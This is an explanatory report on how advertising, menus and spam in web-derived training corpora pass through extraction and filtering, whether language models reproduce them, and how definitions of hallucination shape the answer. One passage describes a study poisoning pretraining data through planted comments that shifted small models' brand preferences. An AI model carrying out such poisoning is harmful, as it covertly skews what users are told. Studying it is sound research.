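# Do Language Models Inherit the Advertising and Clutter of Web Text, and Does This Cause Hallucination?

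## What is a web artefact, and what is a hallucination?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn mostly from text that other programs have copied from web pages. Advertisements, menus, cookie notices and subscription prompts appear around the articles on those pages and sometimes inside them, and some of this clutter survives into the training text. Language models also state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. The clutter could plausibly explain the falsehoods, since a model trained on junk may produce junk. Whether it does depends on the evidence and, to a surprising degree, on how we define "web artefact" and "hallucination".

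### From web page to model

A web page with a recipe for lentil soup can serve as an example. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, downloads the page's code along with that of billions of others. (The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes archives of this kind, and many developers start from them.) Another program then performs text extraction, which turns the code into plain text and is meant to remove whatever is not content. It will usually remove the menu at the top of the page. It may well leave in a newsletter invitation halfway down the recipe, because the site's code marks that line as a paragraph like any other.

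Developers then apply quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which documents or lines to keep. They also deduplicate the collection by removing repeated documents or passages. The soup page reads like ordinary prose, so it probably stays in the collection, along with its newsletter line.

Software next cuts the text into tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a mainly theoretical paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. They attribute these errors mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, since a later DeepSeek model that reasons step by step counts the letters correctly. So at least one kind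 of false answer has little to do with what was on the web.

Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. At each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that this procedure minimises is the cross-entropy loss:

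L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of the training text, p̂ is the model's distribution over texts, and E means the average. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the logarithm turns the loss into a sum with one penalty per token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 1/100.

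What this rewards is matching the text, clutter and all. Suppose that at a certain kind of break in a recipe the newsletter line comes next 5 times in 100. A model that gives the line a probability q pays, on average, −0.05 log q − 0.95 log(1 − q). That sum is smallest when q is exactly 0.05, where it comes to about 0.20. A model that had somehow learned to treat the line as junk, and gave it one chance in a thousand, would pay about 0.35, and a model that ruled the line out altogether would face an infinite penalty. The loss has no term for whether a sentence is useful, or wanted, or true. (Nor does it follow that clean text would give a truthful model: Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted model will make certain errors even when its training text contains none.)

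Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text looks like a recipe blog, the continuation will look like one too, and may include the newsletter line. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by post-training, which uses example answers and rewards to make some continuations much more likely than others. Post-training can make the model less likely to repeat material it learned in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

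### Kinds of web artefact

A web artefact, such as the newsletter line, is text in a training corpus that comes from how a page was built, sold or processed rather than from its content.

Some web artefacts are navigation and sign-up text left over from building the page, such as menus, "read more" links, cookie notices and login prompts. Others are advertising fragments, which promote a product, site or channel, such as product blurbs, discount codes and requests to follow a channel. The newsletter line belongs to both groups, so there is little point in keeping them strictly apart. A spam page contains only promotion, since it exists to attract clicks or raise another page's search ranking. During cleaning, a filter can discard a spam page whole, but it has to remove an advert from a good article line by line.

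Other artefacts come from the way text is processed. Software that scans a printed book may misread letters, join columns or run a page header into the middle of a sentence. Some sites publish unchecked machine translations. Subtitle files often end with a credit for the subtitler, which isn't part of the film's dialogue.

False claims are distinct from web artefacts, although people often call both "bad data". The claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains is false, but when it appears in an article it is part of the content, so a perfect text extractor would keep it. Most artefacts are not false. Menus and invitations to subscribe, for example, make no claims. Some artefacts do introduce falsehoods, such as an advert with a false claim about a pill or a scanning error that turns 1869 into 1889. Even so, a corpus can contain a lot of clutter and few falsehoods, or the reverse.

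### Rival definitions of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation, it first meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summarisation then used it for any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if that part is true.

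This work introduced the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, which most later papers repeat. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji and colleagues, gives the example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The survey states that such output can be correct and add helpful background.

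This works well enough when there is a document to summarise. But a chatbot is often given only a question, and then almost any answer goes beyond the source. If a user asks for the capital of France, the correct answer, "Paris", is strictly an extrinsic hallucination. So researchers have looked for something else to check the output against.

Some definitions of hallucination compare a model's output with the world, while others compare it with the training data. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which is probably closest to what most people now mean by the word. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a set of tests called *HalluLens*, redefine extrinsic hallucination as output that is not consistent with the training data. Suppose a model whose training text stops in September 2023 is later asked about the most recent Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo instead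 of Paris. They argue that this is a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with everything the model had access to. The model would be hallucinating if it described the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties extrinsic hallucination to the training data. "Extrinsic hallucination" therefore has at least two incompatible technical meanings, and readers have to check which one a paper uses.

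Bang and colleagues have a reasonable motive for their definition. Checking whether an output is true requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find and sometimes controversial, while checking it against the training text concerns only what the model could have learned. The remedies also differ, because declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge. Still, the definition is awkward in two ways. First, outsiders can rarely search the training text of a commercial model, so Bang and colleagues have to approximate. They draw questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and ask about invented things that no corpus should contain. Second, the standard is very lenient. An output doesn't count as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and training data that covers a large share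 of the web supports a great many claims.

Liu and colleagues accept that definitions of hallucination vary, and propose that every test must state which reference "world" counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering may call it correct. In their scheme, an output contains a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false in the chosen world, and a claim that no one can settle counts as unknown.

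### An advert, a birthday and a myth

Three cases show how much the choice of definitions matters. In the first, a user asks for a lentil soup recipe, and the model inserts an invitation to join a newsletter between two steps of the method. In the second, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. In the third, a user asks how much of the brain people use, and the model answers ten per cent.

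| Is it a hallucination, if the word means… | Advert in a recipe | Invented birthday | Repeated myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| a plausible falsehood? | No, unless the advert makes a false claim | Yes | Yes |
| output that the prompt does not support? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| output not grounded in the training data? | No | Yes | No |

The birthday counts as a hallucination under every definition, assuming that no web page gives Kalai one of those dates. The myth is false, but many web pages repeat it, so a model that repeats it is faithful to its training text. Bang and colleagues accept that their definition therefore doesn't count it as a hallucination. They complain that people mistake TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, for a test of hallucination when it measures factual accuracy.

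The newsletter advert is hard to classify. The training data amply supports it but the prompt does not, and it is not false because it makes no claim. Bang and colleagues count output that the user's input does not support as *intrinsic* hallucination, so the advert could be an intrinsic hallucination under their scheme even though it is well grounded in the training text. "Degenerate output", which covers gibberish, endless repetition and text unrelated to the prompt, might be a better label, although it is fairly close to what translation researchers first meant by hallucination.

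Real cases can also be mixed. For example, a model may have learned the form of an advert from thousands of pages and then fill it with a discount code that never existed. Only the code is a hallucination in the sense of a falsehood.

Kalai and colleagues remark that their result covers both the "falsehood" and the "not grounded in the training data" definitions, because they assume a training text with no errors, and a false statement cannot be grounded in a text where everything is true. If the text does contain errors, a false statement can be grounded in it, and would then be a hallucination under the first definition but not the second. This report concerns that case, since it asks about a corpus full of adverts and mistakes.

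So the definition of hallucination settles part of the question in advance. If hallucination means output without grounding in the training data, then a model cannot hallucinate by copying that data, however bad it is. Noise could still cause hallucination by confusing the model. Bang and colleagues list noisy and contradictory training text among the possible sources, since a model may blend conflicting passages into something that matches none of them. If hallucination means falsehood, copied myths count as hallucinations that come from the web, but copied adverts mostly do not. A broad definition, fluent output that is false or that nothing in the input supports, covers all three cases and so does not rule out any cause in advance. Anyone using it has to say which condition is meant when output meets only one of them.

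### Inherited and inserted advertising

A chatbot can also show adverts that are unrelated to its training text. OpenAI has run adverts in ChatGPT since February 2026. By October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google's AI search answers also carry adverts, and *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) covers these for the holiday shopping season. Vice reported that Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep its chatbot Claude free of adverts.

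An inserted advert is one that someone paid for and a company placed on purpose. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate software that searches for suitable adverts, an auction that sets placement and price, and a sponsored item that appears below the reply. The model that writes the answer is not involved. No one pays for an inherited advert, and the shop it promotes may have closed years ago. The model produces it by predicting text, and it appears in the body of the answer.

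Advertising can also enter an answer through live search. Many chatbots look up web pages while they answer and add what they find to the prompt, so a promotional page can lead to a promotional answer even if the model was trained on no adverts. In that case the input supports the text, however good or bad it is. The practical way to tell inherited advertising from the other kinds is to run the model without search or an advertising system and see whether the newsletter line still appears.

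## How much advertising and page clutter reaches the training text?

A model can inherit an advert only if the advert's words were in its training text, and most adverts that people see on web pages never get into that text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 pages saved by Common Crawl, but no text adverts in any of them. Of these slots, 92.9% held only an empty placeholder, 6.9% held signs of advertising that the researchers could not classify, and 0.15% held image banners with no sentences in them.

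### Why the slots are empty

When someone opens a news page, the site's server sends the article with an empty container for the advert and a short script. The browser runs the script, which starts an auction among advertisers, and the winning advert fills the container. Common Crawl saves the code the server sends without running the scripts, so its copy of the page has the empty container but not the advert.

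Some other crawlers do run scripts. To test what they would collect, Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser, which waited for the auctions to finish and scrolled down to trigger the slots lower on the page. Most slots now filled. But 75.9% of the advertising units were frames showing content from another company's server. Browsers keep that content separate from the surrounding page, so a text extractor finds no text there. Only 5.6% of the units had text in the page itself, and advertisers wrote none of it. About two thirds of these units were topic links that Google generates when no advert fills a slot (such as "Discover more Programming Computer Microsoft"), and the rest were stray pieces of program code. A crawler that runs scripts may therefore collect a little extra clutter, but it still misses the adverts.

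This doesn't mean that training text is free of advertising. Graf and colleagues wanted to know whether an outsider could slip text into training data by buying advertising space, so they left out every kind of advert that the publisher controls:

- native adverts and sponsored articles, which look like the site's own writing
- affiliate links, which earn the site a commission on sales
- banners that the publisher sells directly to an advertiser
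- adverts that the publisher's own server inserts before it sends the page

Those exclusions make sense for their question, but they leave out most of what matters here. Sponsored articles and the newsletter line in the lentil soup recipe are in the page's code, just as ordinary articles are. If the advertising networks contribute almost nothing, the advertising in a corpus must come mostly from publishers' own promotion and from promotional pages, such as shop pages and spam. This is an inference from what the study ruled out, since Graf and colleagues did not count native adverts or affiliate text.

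### How text extraction lets clutter through

A text extractor then has to sort what the server sends into content and clutter, using fairly crude clues. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, describe the three programs that the largest open corpora use. The oldest, jusText, cuts a page into blocks and scores each one by its length, the share of it that is links, and how many common words such as "the" and "of" it contains. A menu is short and made of links, so jusText removes it. An invitation to subscribe is harder to catch if it is a full sentence with one link. Trafilatura applies a larger set of rules, can fall back on programs such as jusText, and tries to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse uses simple rules about the page's tags and text patterns, and its main advantage is speed.

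To extract text from web pages, FineWeb uses Trafilatura, DCLM uses Resiliparse and Nemotron-CC uses jusText. Older corpora, including C4, instead use the ready-made plain text that Common Crawl supplies alongside its archives. That text contains more boilerplate, meaning menus, footers and other repeated parts of a page.

How much clutter gets through depends heavily on the extraction program. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) covers 2,008 recent pages of seven types, including articles, forums and product pages. An AI model drafted a reference version of each page's main content, and a person reviewed it after further automated checks. The reference also lists short boilerplate phrases that an extractor should leave out. Resiliparse let through 22.8% of these phrases and Trafilatura 6.6%, but Resiliparse also kept more of the content phrases, 74.5% against 69.5%. A third program, Goose3, let through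 only 2.4% of the boilerplate phrases but lost half of the content phrases. No setting seems to let simple rules remove all the clutter and keep the whole article.

These percentages are shares of the marked phrases, so they do not mean that 22.8% of Resiliparse's output is boilerplate. Foley's precision scores come closer to measuring how much of the output is boilerplate. On average, about 22% of the words that Resiliparse returned, and about 15% of Trafilatura's, fell outside the reference content. These scores do not estimate the share in any real corpus, because developers filter the text after extraction and Foley chose the mix of pages for variety.

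Foley wrote the program that ranked first in the test, which is a reason for caution about its rank, but much less of a reason to doubt a comparison between two other programs. Foley also removed advertising tags from the pages before the test, so the leftover text came mainly from menus, sidebars and similar elements. Removing the tags probably changed little, because the advertising slots in saved pages are largely empty.

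How well a program extracts the content also depends on the type of page. Foley scores each program from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines how much of the content it keeps with how much of its output is content. Trafilatura scored 0.92 on articles but 0.58 on forums and 0.56 on product pages. On a forum the comments are the content, so rules meant to remove comments below news articles can delete the discussion. On a page of products, filter panels and navigation sit among the descriptions, so an extractor that keeps the descriptions tends to keep the rest too.

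Developers have had little reason to prefer the cleaner extractor. Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on text from each program. Averaged over three runs, the models scored 28.3 with Resiliparse and 28.6 with Trafilatura on a set of standard tests, a difference well within the noise. Cruder extraction does seem to lower scores. In a comparison in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text had an average test score of 40.6%, while those trained on text from the three extractors scored between 44.0% and 44.7%. But standard tests mostly score answers to set questions, so a model that sometimes added an invitation to subscribe would probably score just as well.

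Extraction also affects which pages survive filtering. Li and colleagues ran the output of the three extractors through the same filters, and only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor. The filters process only the extracted text, so a page can fail because the extractor left in its menu or dropped half its content, even if a better extraction of it would pass.

Extractors can also drop or garble tables. Li and colleagues found that jusText generally drops them. Resiliparse separates the cells with spaces but sometimes merges columns, and Trafilatura can lose cell contents. Merged columns could introduce a falsehood, for instance if a year and the price beside it became one number.

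### From a comment section to the corpus

Reader comments are a useful test of what happens to secondary text that the server does send. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with their own test comments, and ran the copies through Resiliparse and the filters of Dolma 3, a large open corpus.

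Resiliparse kept the test comment in 71.9% of cases. The filters were much harder to pass. Rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. A language filter then kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplied together, the three rates come to 5.5%, and the whole chain is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13% of all crawled pages would end up in the corpus with such a comment still in them. Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%. If Resiliparse captures real comments as often as test comments, the share of crawled pages rises to about 0.18%.

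The 0.13% is a share of the pages that the crawler saved, and the filters discard most of those, whether or not they have comments. Graf and colleagues compare the figure with Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but that is a share of the finished corpus. The share of finished documents that contain comments should be a good deal higher than 0.13%. If pages with comments passed the filters as often as other pages, it would be 0.034 × 0.719, or about 2.4%. The pass rates may differ, since the filters score a page's whole text and a long comment thread changes that text.

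The chain applies to comments in general, most of which are not adverts. It matters for advertising because spammers post in comment sections and the filters keep or reject whole documents, so a promotional comment under a good article can enter the corpus with the article. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on comments that favoured one brand over another, and the models' preferences shifted. The estimate rests on one crawl and one set of filters, and the large AI companies may run crawlers that behave differently.

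### Counting pages of spam and products

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl into 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial and product page. The text had already been extracted with Resiliparse, filtered by a set of rules and deduplicated. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained a much smaller model on those labels to classify the whole corpus.

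Wettig and colleagues' "Spam / Ads" format covers pages that are mainly spam, keywords meant to attract search engines, or short adverts, as well as pages with no apparent purpose. It made up 2.2% of the corpus. Product pages, which describe and promote a product or service, made up 11.5%, and content listings, which include site navigation lists, made up 7.9%. They also selected text from the corpus with two widely used quality filters: FineWeb-Edu, which selects for educational value, and DCLM, which selects for similarity to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

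| Format of page | Cleaned corpus | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Content listing | 7.9% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

On these figures, ordinary shop pages supply about five times as much promotional text as outright spam. Either filter reduces product pages and spam together from 13.7% of the text to between 4% and 5%, which is still a lot of promotion in a corpus of trillions of tokens. However, much of the original 13.7% is content rather than clutter. A page that describes a kettle is mostly about the kettle, and Wettig and colleagues also count university course descriptions as product pages.

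The shares appear to count tokens rather than pages, so if spam pages tend to be short, they make up a larger share of pages than of text. The labels also contain errors. On pages where the large model was confident, the small model's labels matched its labels 91.8% of the time, and 80.5% of the time for the format the small model handled worst. Such errors matter most for a small category. If the small model wrongly put 1% of all the other text under "Spam / Ads", nearly half of the text in that 2.2% would be mislabeled.

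A bigger limitation for this question is that each page gets only one label. Wettig and colleagues class recipes as tutorials, so the whole lentil soup page counts as a tutorial, including the newsletter line. Their figures measure how much text comes from pages whose main purpose is promotion, but not how many advertising fragments appear on other pages.

### Leftovers inside ordinary pages

*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the clutter inside pages. Its corpus began with 248.4 billion documents from 101 Common Crawl snapshots, again extracted with Resiliparse, and ended with 23.6 billion, or about 24 trillion tokens. Most documents were removed for reasons other than clutter. Deduplication removed 71.6% of them, and a language filter removed about half of the rest because they were not in English. Quality filters then removed about 11 billion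 documents, less than 5% of the original number.

A small language model then labelled every remaining document in twelve ways, and one of these labels concerns extraction artefacts. It has four main values:

- no artefacts
- leftover HTML, the code in which web pages are written
- text extraction errors, such as broken formulas, garbled characters and badly converted tables
- irrelevant content, meaning headers, footers, menus or sidebars that the extractor kept by mistake

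A separate label marks missing content, such as text that breaks off or a "click here" with nothing left to click. Each label can have a secondary value, so one document can be marked for both leftover code and a stray menu.

This is close to the definition of a web artefact used here, and it would be the natural place to look for an overall rate. Unfortunately the small model is weak on exactly this label. On a random sample it agreed with the reference annotations 79% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 71%. Researchers express this with a statistic called kappa:

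κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The small model scored only 0.27. The larger model used to train it scored 0.74, with 93% observed agreement, but would have been too expensive to run on billions of documents. Hojel and colleagues point out that kappa exaggerates the gap between the two models because it becomes very sensitive when chance agreement is high. Even so, the labels are probably better for finding examples of artefacts than for counting them.

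Some artefacts escape this kind of check because they are part of the main text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021), the best-known early audit of a web corpus, examined C4, which developers had built with simple cleaning rules. Google's collection of patents from around the world, patents.google.com, supplied more tokens than any other site. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require applications in a language other than English, so C4 contains machine translations of them. Many others were paper documents that software had scanned and converted to text. A text extractor would not be expected to remove a mistranslated claim or a misread digit from a patent, because the passage around it is the content of the page. Dodge and colleagues did not measure how many errors the translation and scanning had introduced, and C4 is now an old corpus.

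### Spam in Chinese text

The audits so far mostly cover English. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the Chinese text in mC4, a multilingual relative of C4. It estimates that 2 to 3% of that text consists of phrases associated with pornography, online gambling, unofficial game servers or dubious video sites, along with some phrases that are out of place.

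The method is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues wanted one that would also work for companies that keep their training data secret. Software builds a model's list of tokens by repeatedly joining the pairs that occur together most often, so common phrases tend to get an early place in the list. From other corpora, Zhang and colleagues worked out roughly how a token's place in the list relates to its frequency. They then built such a list from a sample of mC4 and used a language model, aided by search results, to flag the polluted tokens. The polluted share is:

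R = Σ F(t)·S(t) over polluted tokens / Σ F(t)·S(t) over all Chinese tokens

Here F(t) is the estimated frequency of a token t, and S(t) is its size in bytes, at three bytes per Chinese character. The resulting estimate was 3.13%. Because mC4 is public, the researchers could also check the polluted tokens by hand and count how often they occurred, which gave 2.14%. The second figure is more trustworthy, and the gap suggests that the indirect method can be off by about half.

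The 2.14% figure for the Chinese part of mC4 covers only the spam phrases themselves, wherever they occur, while the 2.2% for spam and adverts in the English corpus of Wettig and colleagues covers all the text on pages that are mainly spam. The pages containing the Chinese phrases must make up more than 2.14% of the text, so the Chinese corpus is probably the more polluted of the two. Language may not be the reason, because the Chinese corpus is also older and was cleaned differently. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate other languages. They mention a report of similar tokens in Korean, but otherwise leave the question to people who can read the text.

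Their main example from mC4 also shows that the measured amount of advertising depends heavily on whether one counts phrases or pages. The example is a Chinese news page that is mostly ordinary news, but one gambling phrase appears 67 times, clustered at the beginning and end of the text. A scheme that gives each page one label would most likely count it as a news article.

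## Do language models repeat advertising and page clutter?

In the lentil soup example, pretraining rewarded the model for giving the newsletter line exactly the probability it had in the corpus. The same holds for any other clutter, because the loss is the sum of two parts:

L(p̂) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p̂)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the training text is and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ p̂) measures how far the model's distribution p̂ is from the text's distribution p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when they match. A base model that reached this point would produce newsletter sign-up requests as often as they appear in the corpus in the same context.

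### From probabilities to output

Suppose 2% of the articles in a corpus end with a request to subscribe to a newsletter. If a perfect base model completes 1,000 articles that lack only their endings, with each token sampled according to its probability, about 20 of the results will contain such a request.

Most software favours likely tokens more strongly than this, so the chance of a rare token depends heavily on the settings. One common method is to lower the "temperature" t, which replaces each probability p with p^(1/t) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the plea has a 2% chance and a single alternative has the other 98%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the plea's chance to about 0.4%. Another method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach some total probability. A total of 90% would exclude the plea in this example.

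The extreme case is to take the most likely token every time. If every article has the same 2% chance of a plea, the model never writes one. But this method can make an artefact more common than it was in the corpus if the artefact dominates in some contexts. Suppose that 3% of the articles come from sites that add a plea to two thirds of their pages, and that no other site adds one. The overall rate is still 2%. If the model can recognise those sites by their style, a plea is the most likely continuation for every article from them, so the model writes one 3% of the time.

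These settings also act on one token at a time. Once the model has written "Sign up for our", it is likely to complete the request whichever setting is used.

Real models only approximate the minimum of the loss, so the argument gives a tendency, not a precise rate. It also applies to a base model continuing a web page. The loss favors predicting clutter only where clutter tends to follow, and a question typed into a chatbot does not resemble the end of an article.

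### Memorisation and repeated text

A model can write a plea to sign up for a newsletter in its own words or copy a particular one, which requires memorisation. Many later researchers use the definition from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A passage in the training data is extractable if the model, prompted with some text that immediately precedes it there and always choosing the most likely next token, reproduces the passage exactly. For example, if the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable.

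They tested the GPT-Neo family, whose largest model has 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile, the public corpus on which its developers had trained it. A model passed only if it got the next 50 tokens right, or about 25 words. The share of extractable passages rose with three things:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the corpus, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times.
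- **Length of the prompt.** The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450.

*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) confirms that models reproduce more memorised text when given longer prompts, and finds that this effect is stronger in larger models.

The percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues chose many passages that are repeated in the corpus. They estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of the whole corpus. To check that the models were not just good at guessing, they also tested GPT-2, an older model trained on other data, on the same passages. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

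Language models could plausibly memorise page clutter, since a site may print the same footer on thousands of pages. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched C4 for repeated text. Although C4's developers had already removed many repeated paragraphs, they found one 61-word passage of advice about wedding designs 61,036 times and a notice telling visitors how to download and rate a wallpaper image 40,340 times. They also found text generated from templates, such as adverts for parking near a restaurant that differed only in the restaurant's name.

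Templates matter because a model can learn a passage from near-copies of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models on the same 33.6 billion tokens of filtered web text and recorded which passages each could complete word for word. The smallest model completed 76,648 passages, and one with 2.8 billion parameters completed 175,813. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some were simple patterns that any model could continue, but many had near-duplicates left in the corpus. When the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared five tokens in a row with a passage, the models completed only about 1%.

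A model can therefore memorise a footer that changes slightly from site to site as easily as one that never changes. But it prints the footer only if the prompt leads up to it.

### What models write without a prompt

The most direct way to look for page furniture is to run a base model on an empty prompt and read the output. Lee and colleagues did this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that they had trained on C4. They drew 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens each. Between 1.6% and 1.9% of the tokens belonged to runs of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the corpus. (Training on a deduplicated version of C4 cut this about tenfold.)

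The researchers print a selection of the copied passages and remark that most memorised output tends to come from advertisements. One passage, which occurs 5,497 times in C4, offers to arrange a first meeting with a tradesman and gives a phone number. An advert for family holiday lodges with fishing lakes occurs 571 times. Repetition also had a strong effect. When the model was given the opening of a passage that C4 repeats, about 36% of the tokens it wrote were copied, compared with 0.4% for a passage that occurs only once.

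This is probably the best evidence that a base model reproduces advertising, but it has gaps. Lee and colleagues' remark about advertisements is an impression from reading the output, and they give no count. Most of the printed examples also look like the main text of promotional pages, so they don't show an advert interrupting an article about something else. However, the 1.6–1.9% covers only exact copies. It leaves out adverts the model generated without copying, and there should be many of those because the corpus contains so many shop pages. The few unselected samples in *Step-unrolled Denoising Autoencoders for Text Generation* (2021), from a model trained on C4 by a different method, include a line about a piece "we have in our shop".

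*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) sorts text memorised by GPT-2 into categories. The researchers generated 600,000 samples, two thirds from an empty prompt and the rest from a few words of web text, and picked out 1,800 that seemed likely to contain memorised text. They confirmed 604 memorised passages. The largest category was general news, with 109 passages. Promotional text, including adverts for books, beauty products and software, had 45. Licences, terms of use and copyright notices had 54, and menus, instructions and prompts, such as a request to enter an email address, had 11. A passage could belong to several categories, so these three cover at most 110 passages, or 18%. This percentage describes only the passages the researchers extracted and does not measure how often GPT-2 writes such text.

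The same experiment produced text closer to page clutter. In one set of 200,000 samples generated from an empty prompt, several hundred were copies of the user guidelines of the streaming site Vaughn Live. GPT-2 also reproduced lists of headlines from the news site The Hill in a fixed layout, with vertical bars between the headlines, "MORE" at the end, and the word "ADVERTISEMENT". That word was presumably the label of an advertising slot, which would fit Graf and colleagues' finding that Common Crawl contained such slots without the adverts.

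The evidence for newer models is less direct. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) analyzes 256,000 samples from 16 open models in the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. Each prompt was a short neutral opening, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark. The prompts left out the chat template, the set of markers that normally separates the user's message from the model's answer. These choices were meant to get around the effects of post-training, which all 16 models had been through, so the study did not test base models.

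Most of the output was coherent, and programming and mathematics were among the five most common topics in every model family. Kwon and Zou's examples of page clutter come from the 6.8% of samples in which the model got stuck repeating a phrase. One Llama sample repeats "Click here to follow us on Facebook", with matching lines for Twitter and Instagram. Other samples repeat the contact details for an event, an invitation to follow a book's author on social media, and a Chinese news site's offer to pay for tips. Kwon and Zou estimate the rate of social media accounts and email addresses at 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all samples or only of the repetitive ones.

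Most of the addresses they checked did not exist, although one Llama sample contained links to real personal accounts. This is one case where clutter leads to falsehood. "Follow us" lines have much the same wording everywhere, but the account name differs from site to site. A model can learn the wording from thousands of pages without memorising any particular name, and then complete the line with an invented one. The line about the book's author gives the handle as "@authorname", which suggests the model had learned little more than the template.

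The direct evidence is limited. Base models can reproduce adverts, terms of use and slot labels, but the clearest figures come from models that are small and old by current standards. Kwon and Zou sorted their coherent samples by topic, so a newsletter line at the end of a sensible article would not have affected their results. Testing the 2% example above would require counting how often a model adds clutter to otherwise ordinary text, which none of these researchers did.

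### Copying in everyday use

Chatbots copy some web text in everyday use. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much they copy when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave 2024 versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini 3,696 ordinary requests across 15 kinds of task, such as writing a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on changing a tyre.

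The companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers searched for matches to the models' output in 10 terabytes of web text from before March 2022. They counted text as copied if it was part of a run of at least 50 characters, roughly eight to ten words, that appeared in that collection. They allowed for text the model could have taken from the prompt. The share of copied text ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in real conversations with somewhat older models. The true figures may be higher, since the models probably also learned from newer and private text.

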